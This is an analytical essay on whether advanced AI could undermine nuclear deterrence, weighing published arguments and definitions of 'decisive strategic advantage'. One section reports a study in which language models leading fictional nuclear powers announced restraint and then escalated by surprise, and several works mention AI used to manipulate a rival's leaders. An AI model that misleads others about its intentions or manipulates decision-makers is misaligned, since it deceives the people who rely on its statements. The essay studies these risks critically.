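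These were mostly conventional threats, and few people would have believed a nuclear one over Panama. Japan in 1945 is a closer comparison because nuclear weapons were involved. In July, while the atomic bomb was still secret, the Allies threatened "prompt and utter destruction" without mentioning it, and Japan did not surrender. It surrendered in August, after two nuclear attacks, a Soviet declaration of war, and an Allied reply that left room for the emperor to remain. Historians still disagree about which of these mattered most.

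The Soviet Union's neighbours faced a similar choice in 1939, though neither side had nuclear weapons. Moscow demanded military bases from Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which agreed. The following summer it demanded new governments, sent in more troops and annexed all three. Finland refused the Soviet demands for territory and fought. It lost the war and about a tenth of its land, but remained independent. The Baltic states show that a much weaker country may give in without a fight, and why B might refuse even a modest first demand from A.

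A country that cannot retaliate does not necessarily obey, but we cannot infer from these cases how often B would yield. When the stronger side's threats failed, its overwhelming power allowed it to attack, and it often did. A threat to use drones or malware might be easier to believe than a nuclear one, but A's promise to stop would be no more believable.

### Language models in simulated crises

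Kenneth Payne of King's College London studied how AI systems handle nuclear threats by having three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, lead fictional nuclear powers on both sides of a crisis. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) covers 21 games with a total of 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Their 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the software replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

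In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 had nuclear superiority, with a rating of 57 percent to its opponents' 43, but lost all four games against the other two models. It usually announced restraint and then showed it, and its opponents learned that they could escalate safely. In games with a deadline, it won six and lost two. Payne concludes that superiority was useless to GPT-5.2 until it was willing to use its weapons.

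GPT-5.2's six losses included all four of its open-ended games. If deadlines made no difference, there would be only about a 3 percent chance of this. But each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of other features of the scenario. GPT-5.2 also played Gemini, the weakest model overall, in five of its eight deadline games and only one of its open-ended games. Against Claude alone, though, it still lost all three open-ended games and won all three with deadlines.

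Payne attributes the change to opponents' beliefs about whether GPT-5.2 would use its weapons. The models' written reasoning suggests otherwise, since several opponents were still predicting restraint just before GPT-5.2 escalated. In one game, GPT-5.2 succeeded through surprise rather than a threat. It behaved cautiously for 18 turns and then ordered a large nuclear campaign on the 19th, while Gemini expected a conventional attack. An accident turned the campaign into all-out war. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war only one other time, also by accident, after it had chosen to issue a final nuclear warning.

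Threats rarely worked in these games. Only 25 percent of nuclear-level actions, which included signals and threats as well as attacks, led the opponent to de-escalate. For actions at or above the use of tactical nuclear weapons, the figure was 18 percent. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a minimal one to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them in any game. A state with a large advantage could therefore win these games by taking territory or escalating, but it could not get its opponent to concede.

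The results show how three models played a game with fictional countries and no real casualties. They are not evidence of how governments behave, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released newer models that might play differently.

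## What published arguments about AI claim and what they support

Writers who expect AI to overturn nuclear deterrence usually argue in detail that State A could find and destroy State B's weapons. They then draw conclusions about A's power over B that also depend on whether A would be safe from retaliation, whether B believes A's threats, and whether A is willing to act on them. Some sceptics make the opposite mistake, showing that a few weapons would survive and concluding that little would change.

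### From finding submarines to "complete dominance"

The best-known case for military dominance through AI is *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He expects superintelligent AI to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years in AI could become a lead of decades in weapons. His example is the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died.

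He thinks a lead of this kind would probably be enough to destroy a rival's nuclear deterrent. He argues that better sensors could locate mobile launchers and even the quietest submarines, and that millions or billions of mouse-sized drones could slip behind enemy lines to find and sabotage the weapons. Automated factories could build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. AI might also discover something entirely new, such as a way to deactivate every weapon remotely. The sensors and drones are reasons to expect a disarming capability, and the interceptors are a reason to expect some protection from any weapons that survive. He raises remote deactivation only as a possibility and gives no mechanism for it.

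Aschenbrenner writes that the leader could obliterate a rival's military power "without taking significant casualties", and that a lead of a couple of years "would mean complete dominance". His evidence that missile defence can work is Iran's 2024 attack on Israel, in which he says the defenders intercepted "99%" of 300 missiles. If those missiles had been nuclear, the 1 percent that got through would have caused three nuclear explosions. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a LessWrong post, estimates that the United States would need more than 1,600 interceptors in orbit to be sure of destroying a single North Korean Hwasong-18, so thousands of interceptors per missile may not be excessive. Those interceptors also would not stop a bomb that arrived by ship.

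The claim of "complete dominance" needs several further premises. Rivals must find out about A's advantage and believe in it. They must expect A to attack if they refuse its demands and to leave them alone if they comply, or else A must be prepared to conquer and govern them. The advantage must also outlast their efforts to copy it or hide from it. The Gulf War doesn't support these premises. Iraq ignored American threats, so the coalition had to drive it out of Kuwait by force, and Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another 12 years. Even with its advanced technology, the coalition had no confirmed kills of mobile Scud launchers.

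Aschenbrenner suggests that a lead of months might be enough, because small drone swarms could threaten every opposing leader and official, and their families, with instant death. That would be coercion without a disarming capability. But B would still have its missiles, and its leaders could arrange for someone else to fire them if they were killed, as Britain and the Soviet Union did.

He says more about whether dictators would use such power than about whether American presidents would. He fears that authoritarian states would use superintelligence for world conquest, and wants the United States to use its lead to enforce safety rules on everyone else. He also thinks the United States will lose much of that lead unless its laboratories get far better at protecting their secrets from China. His advice to protect those secrets depends only on the premise that falling behind would be dangerous,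 so it would be just as sound if no country could ever disarm another.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a similar mechanism to argue for the opposite policy. One of its reasons not to race is that a state that knows where its opponent's weapons are could attack with a "much lower risk" of retaliation. "Much lower" is more careful than "complete dominance", but a much lower risk can still be large. Suppose A knows the position of all 100 of B's launchers and succeeds 99 percent of the time at each of the remaining steps of tracking, reaching and destroying a launcher. A would still have only about a 5 percent chance of destroying them all.

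### Arguments that need only fear

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicts that a bid for dominance will provoke sabotage by rivals. This argument assumes much less than Aschenbrenner's, because the bid doesn't have to succeed to provoke sabotage. The paper warns of two outcomes. A "strategic monopoly" would upset the nuclear balance and "subnuclear dominance" would not, but a rival might commit sabotage to prevent either. Evidence that submarines will stay hidden therefore doesn't refute the argument. The argument also provides no evidence that AI could find submarines.

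They do need rivals to fear losing the AI race more than the consequences of sabotage. One reason to doubt that rivals do, Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours, is that governments know what a nuclear war would look like but are much less sure what life would be like if another country had won the race, or whether it would be so bad.

Goldstein and Salib argue that if artificial general intelligence (AGI) leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner of the AI race will not rule the world. The winner might easily win proxy wars. If the United States lost the race, it might be unable to stop China from expanding in the South China Sea, but it could still defend its own territory. If AGI undermines deterrence, they argue, it endangers international security no matter who wins the race.

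In the second outcome, the first nuclear-armed country to develop AGI would soon be the only nuclear-armed country, and could then "dictate terms to the rest of the world". It might annex large territories or demand tribute under threat of annihilation. The tribute scenario assumes that the country would be willing to annihilate those that refused to pay, and that those that paid would expect to be safe. The United States was the only nuclear-armed country for four years and collected no tribute.

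Goldstein and Salib are unsure that AGI could disarm anyone. A nuclear warhead is a primitive device that can work without a computer, and nobody can hack directly into a weapon that is not on a network. AI might still attack the systems that transmit launch orders. They warn that people who discuss AI often underrate it, but also often imagine a godlike AI for which nothing is difficult.

Their warning about instability doesn't depend on settling this. A country that feared for its arsenal might let more people order a launch, or build a "dead hand" that fires unless someone sends a coded message at regular intervals to stop it. It might even threaten to explode a hidden stockpile on its own soil, hoping that the damage to the climate would deter an attacker with a perfect missile shield. All of these measures make an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely. Governments might adopt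 them even if AGI cannot disarm anyone, because they think it can. The two possibilities leave out this case.

### Pimpale's step to "enormous leverage"

Pimpale makes the most detailed technical argument. He defines "nuclear primacy" as the ability to carry out a counterforce strike without retaliation, which combines a disarming capability with immunity. He concludes that a country that achieved it would "wield enormous leverage, as it could credibly threaten to win just about any war".

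The word "credibly" implies that B would expect A to carry out its threat. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale treats this as an unsolved problem. B would not know whether A was prepared to use its capability, because nuclear war would badly harm even the winner and A would have a reason to bluff. He suggests that the two countries could hold joint war games or agree to assume the worst about each other. His most speculative idea is to train AI systems to imitate each country's leaders. But players in a war game risk nothing, and B would have little reason to trust a simulation of A's president that A had built.

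The strike also needs secrecy, which A would lose by using its capability as leverage. Pimpale's covert attacker might disguise weapons in orbit as a data centre, but an attacker seeking leverage would have to show B what it can do, and B would then send out its trucks and submarines. Evidence that A could succeed by surprise therefore doesn't show that it could succeed after making a threat.

Missile defence makes this harder to resolve. Pimpale says that it makes the whole scheme viable, but also that A would need three to five years to build it and could hardly do so in secret. An attacker would therefore probably have to choose between a large shield and surprise. Pimpale's conclusion about leverage thus depends more on whether A can overcome B's countermeasures faster than B invents them, and less on how well A's satellites can find B's submarines.

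He also considers other ways B could retaliate. He argues that A could defend against Russia's Poseidon torpedo, which can only attack coastal targets, by placing sonar near A's major ports and destroying the weapon with ordinary torpedoes. He finds it harder to counter bombs designed to produce as much fallout as possible, which B could explode on its own territory without using a missile. He estimates that they might kill tens of thousands to millions of people in A, and thinks they would probably be a good deterrent even against a country with a large AI lead, if enough of them went off.

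Pimpale's conclusion lists only three conditions for a decisive strategic advantage. A must delay or prevent a launch on warning, neutralise most of B's hidden forces, and have a missile defence that can absorb the rest. A could meet all three and still suffer what he calls unacceptable damage from fallout. He argues that B might not build bombs that would cause such fallout, because A could try to destroy them first, they would kill many of B's own people, and other countries might impose sanctions. These reasons make the threat less likely, but his argument still needs a fourth condition, that B has no such weapon.

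Pimpale's longer article also describes what A might gain from its leverage. B might give A access to minerals, farmland and markets, or surrender its claims in space, because it would expect worse terms every year it waited. A could make its own promises believable by putting up collateral that B would receive if A broke the agreement, such as the designs of A's previous generation of missiles or the weights of an AI model. The collateral is meant to make yielding safe for B, but it protects B only while the older technology can still do A serious harm. If A's lead keeps growing, as Pimpale expects, the collateral loses its value as A becomes more tempted to break its promise.

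### What "decisive strategic advantage" means

Several of these arguments depend on the phrase "decisive strategic advantage" (DSA). Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the phrase "conflates a lot of different things". He and Rodriguez had just been discussing the American nuclear monopoly, which gave the United States something like a decisive advantage that it did not use.

Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in 2014 for an advantage large enough to achieve complete world domination. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale says Bostrom distinguished having such an advantage from being willing to use it. Pimpale rejects this distinction, arguing that a weapon its owner would never use can hardly count as decisive. His later article on counterforce strikes uses a different definition, which doesn't mention willingness. Patell and Guest use yet another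 definition, by Coates.

| Source of the definition | What the state can do | How long the advantage must last | Must the state be willing to use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Dominate the world | Long enough to take control | No |
| Pimpale, in his first article | Stop all others from developing stronger technology than its own | Long enough to keep them behind | Yes |
| Pimpale, on counterforce strikes | Disarm all other nuclear states at once without suffering unacceptable damage | Long enough to strike | No |
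| Coates | Secure the outcomes it prefers across all levers of power | Indefinitely | No |

Suppose that for six months, until B's new submarines went to sea, A could disarm every rival. During that time, A would have a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) by Pimpale's counterforce definition but not by Coates's. By Bostrom's definition, the answer would depend on whether six months was long enough to take over the world. Now suppose that several countries agree to run a single joint AI project and punish anyone who starts another. Pimpale says in his first article that such a treaty, if enforceable, would give the project's leaders a DSA, even though no country would have disarmed another.

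Someone can therefore establish a DSA in one sense and draw a conclusion about another. They might show that AI could find and destroy nearly all of B's weapons, call this a DSA, and conclude that a state with a DSA can impose its preferences forever. The evidence supports a DSA under Pimpale's counterforce definition, but the conclusion uses Coates's definition. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) mixes the two meanings when it describes the view that AI can produce a DSA. It defines a DSA as a lead that its holder can maintain indefinitely, and it quotes Aschenbrenner's statement that the advantage "would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents". But that statement introduces a passage about destroying weapons, which gives no reason to think that the advantage would be permanent.

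The definitions also affect how likely a DSA seems. Patell and Guest report that Coates thinks sole possession of powerful AI is unlikely to produce one, because many demanding technical conditions would have to hold before the expected harm from retaliation fell to an acceptable level. Immunity of roughly the kind Pimpale describes is thus only one requirement for Coates's DSA. Even if Pimpale is right that AI makes a disarming strike possible, Coates could still be right that a DSA is unlikely.

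### What the sceptics leave open

Winter-Levy and Lalwani mainly argue that A would need near-certainty, could not test its plan and would face a rival that responds. This is a strong answer to predictions of a splendid first strike. The summary published with Rodriguez's interview goes further, saying that even if AI made a first strike 95 percent effective, "the geopolitical stakes remain unchanged", because the surviving weapons could still do vast harm and because the United States did not exploit its nuclear monopoly.

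B's surviving weapons may well be enough to deter an attack in peacetime. But a strike that effective would considerably change the stakes in a crisis, even though B could still retaliate. It lowers A's critical risk to about 5 percent, even without missile defence, and B, knowing this, might fire early.

The claims Winter-Levy and Lalwani make in the interview are more careful than those in the summary. Winter-Levy says the value of damage limitation is still debated, and that what counts as unacceptable damage depends on the stakes, the leaders and their psychology. The requirement of near-certainty follows only if A's leaders consider the loss of even a few cities unacceptable. Most leaders probably would, but one who did not could still start a war. In the comments on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, the post's author similarly says that a government that tolerates risk would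 be willing to attack with a smaller lead.

Winter-Levy also says the world could become very dangerous even if every country kept its second-strike capability. Rivals that feared AI might drive their launchers faster, send their crews fewer messages, or let lower-ranking officers order a launch, each of which would make accidents more likely. Lalwani advises governments to be careful how they talk about racing to build a wonder weapon. Both therefore accept that fear can do harm even when the capability people fear doesn't exist.

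They do not claim that B's weapons will survive at any speed of AI progress. Winter-Levy compares how fast AI progress turns into military advantage with how fast threatened states adapt, and says a dangerous window opens whenever adaptation is slower. He mentions an argument by Edward Geist of RAND that some of the search problems may be beyond even extremely advanced AI, but is not sure he would go that far.

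Sceptics sometimes assume that primacy brings leverage, much as believers such as Pimpale do. Early in the interview, Winter-Levy says that if AI did undermine nuclear deterrence, it could make a state "unrivalled in its capabilities to threaten, coerce and dominate its adversaries". He adds only later that the United States lost in Vietnam and Afghanistan despite its technological dominance.

A might also weaken B without threatening its missiles, a strategy that *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* calls "escalation management". A would build up its conventional forces and economy, then demand one concession at a time, each too small to justify a nuclear war. It might also use AI to persuade B's elite that resistance was hopeless. The post expects B's own AI advisers to protect its leaders from such manipulation. It also admits that nobody can predict which demand would make B fire,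 since the decision may depend on a leader's personal honour. Winter-Levy agrees that new forms of power could "route around" nuclear weapons, but notes that sanctions, cyberattacks and propaganda have a poor record against nuclear-armed states. B's surviving missiles limit what A can demand, but B could lose a great deal before A reaches that limit.

### Other ways to divide the question

Pruet and colleagues divide the subject by cause: AI might change how states deter and project force, which resources make them powerful, and how well they understand their rivals. One development can therefore affect several of the four claims. For example, they ask whether AI could infer protected information from unprotected facts. If it could, A might find B's launchers more easily, but B might also discover that A was looking for them.

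They also distinguish gradual from abrupt progress. If the benefits of AI arrive gradually, the weaker country loses more by attacking than by waiting, but it has a stronger reason to attack first if AI suddenly provides a decisive advantage. Richard Danzig, a former US secretary of the navy whom they interviewed, doubted that better AI would automatically become military power. He compared a military that cannot absorb AI to someone sitting at a feast with his jaw wired shut. A country might have the best AI in the world but no disarming capability because its armed forces had not learned to use it.

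The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) treats perceptions of technology separately from the reliability of AI in nuclear command, control and communications. This distinction is useful because beliefs about a rival's technology can be wrong. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* recalls that British and American weather aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters, yet some senior American officials refused to believe it until they saw more evidence. Mistaken beliefs about a rival's AI could last much longer, because an AI breakthrough leaves no fallout to collect.

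### Whether a large enough lead makes the distinctions idle

Someone who believes AI could undermine nuclear deterrence might object that these distinctions matter only when the lead is small. On this view, a state a century ahead of its rival would find every weapon and stop every missile, and everyone would know it.

The claims do have a common cause, as the objection says, so treating them as independent is a mistake. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that AI transforms military technology as much as Aschenbrenner expects, and that each of Pimpale's three conditions is 95 percent likely to hold if it does and 10 percent likely if it does not. Each condition is then 52.5 percent likely overall. Multiplying the three figures gives a 14 percent chance that all of them hold, but the correct answer is about 43 percent. A sceptic who lists many requirements and multiplies their probabilities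 can easily make a disarming strike look less likely than it is.

However, if "large enough" means large enough to make every claim true, the objection is true by definition and has no bearing on any lead a country might actually have. Delaney writes that supremacy depends on the gap between the two countries, and that there is no discrete threshold at which superintelligence brings it. Pimpale's 2026 estimate of the American lead over China is seven months. Someone who thinks seven months is enough has to explain what A could build in that time and what B would do meanwhile.

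The size of the American lead also depends on the rival. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* predicts that the United States probably could not overcome China's deterrent, because China has its own AI industry, but that Russia, which has almost none, would eventually become vulnerable. China might treat an American attack on Russia as a warning that it was next.

Even if every claim eventually came true, they would probably come true at different times. Pimpale himself expects A's satellites and interceptors to affect policy before they are complete, as rivals expand their arsenals and rely more on launch on warning. Sabotage and preventive war would be most tempting during those years, when B would fear being disarmed but could still retaliate.

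A larger lead does not make every claim more likely. In Tan's formula, better odds of success lower the minimum prize that would justify an attack. But a country that is very far ahead may have less to gain from attacking, since it could get much of what it wants through trade, and it has less reason to fear waiting. B would also have more reason to doubt that A would stop after a first concession, so A's threats might work less well. If A's lead came from discoveries made inside a data centre, B might not believe the lead exists.

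The objection is strongest for the link between disarming B and being immune to it, because an overwhelming lead would probably bring both. Today's facts about noisy oceans and cheap decoys would then matter little. Whether A attacked would depend on the goals of its leaders or AI systems, and Aschenbrenner's claims about sensors and drones are not evidence of those goals.

The table gives each work's position on the four claims and its main conclusion.

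| Work | A can destroy most of B's forces | A is immune to retaliation | Others believe A can disarm B | A is willing to strike | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* | Gives reasons | Asserts it, with some reasons | Expects China to see the danger | Fears it of dictators; assumes American threats would work | A lead of a couple of years means complete dominance |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Treat it as possible | Treat it as possible | Rely on it | Assume rivals will fear it | Rivals will sabotage a bid for dominance |
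| Goldstein and Salib | Give reasons for doubt | Assume it if AGI disables rival arsenals | Rely on it for their warning | Assume it if deterrence fails | AGI either leaves deterrence intact or endangers everyone |
| Pimpale | Gives reasons | Gives reasons, but fallout bombs are an exception | Gives reasons | Mostly sets it aside | Primacy would bring enormous leverage |
| *Against racing to AGI* | Gives reasons | Claims only a lower risk | Does not rely on it | Does not rely on it | Nuclear instability is a reason not to race |
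| Winter-Levy and Lalwani, in 80,000 Hours | Doubt that A could destroy everything | Give reasons against | Accept that fear is dangerous | Give reasons for restraint | Deterrence will probably survive, with more arms racing |
| *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* | Thinks it possible with a large lead | Doubts it against China | Does not rely on it | Says it depends on what the attacker values | Deterrence buys time, which helps only states that have AI |
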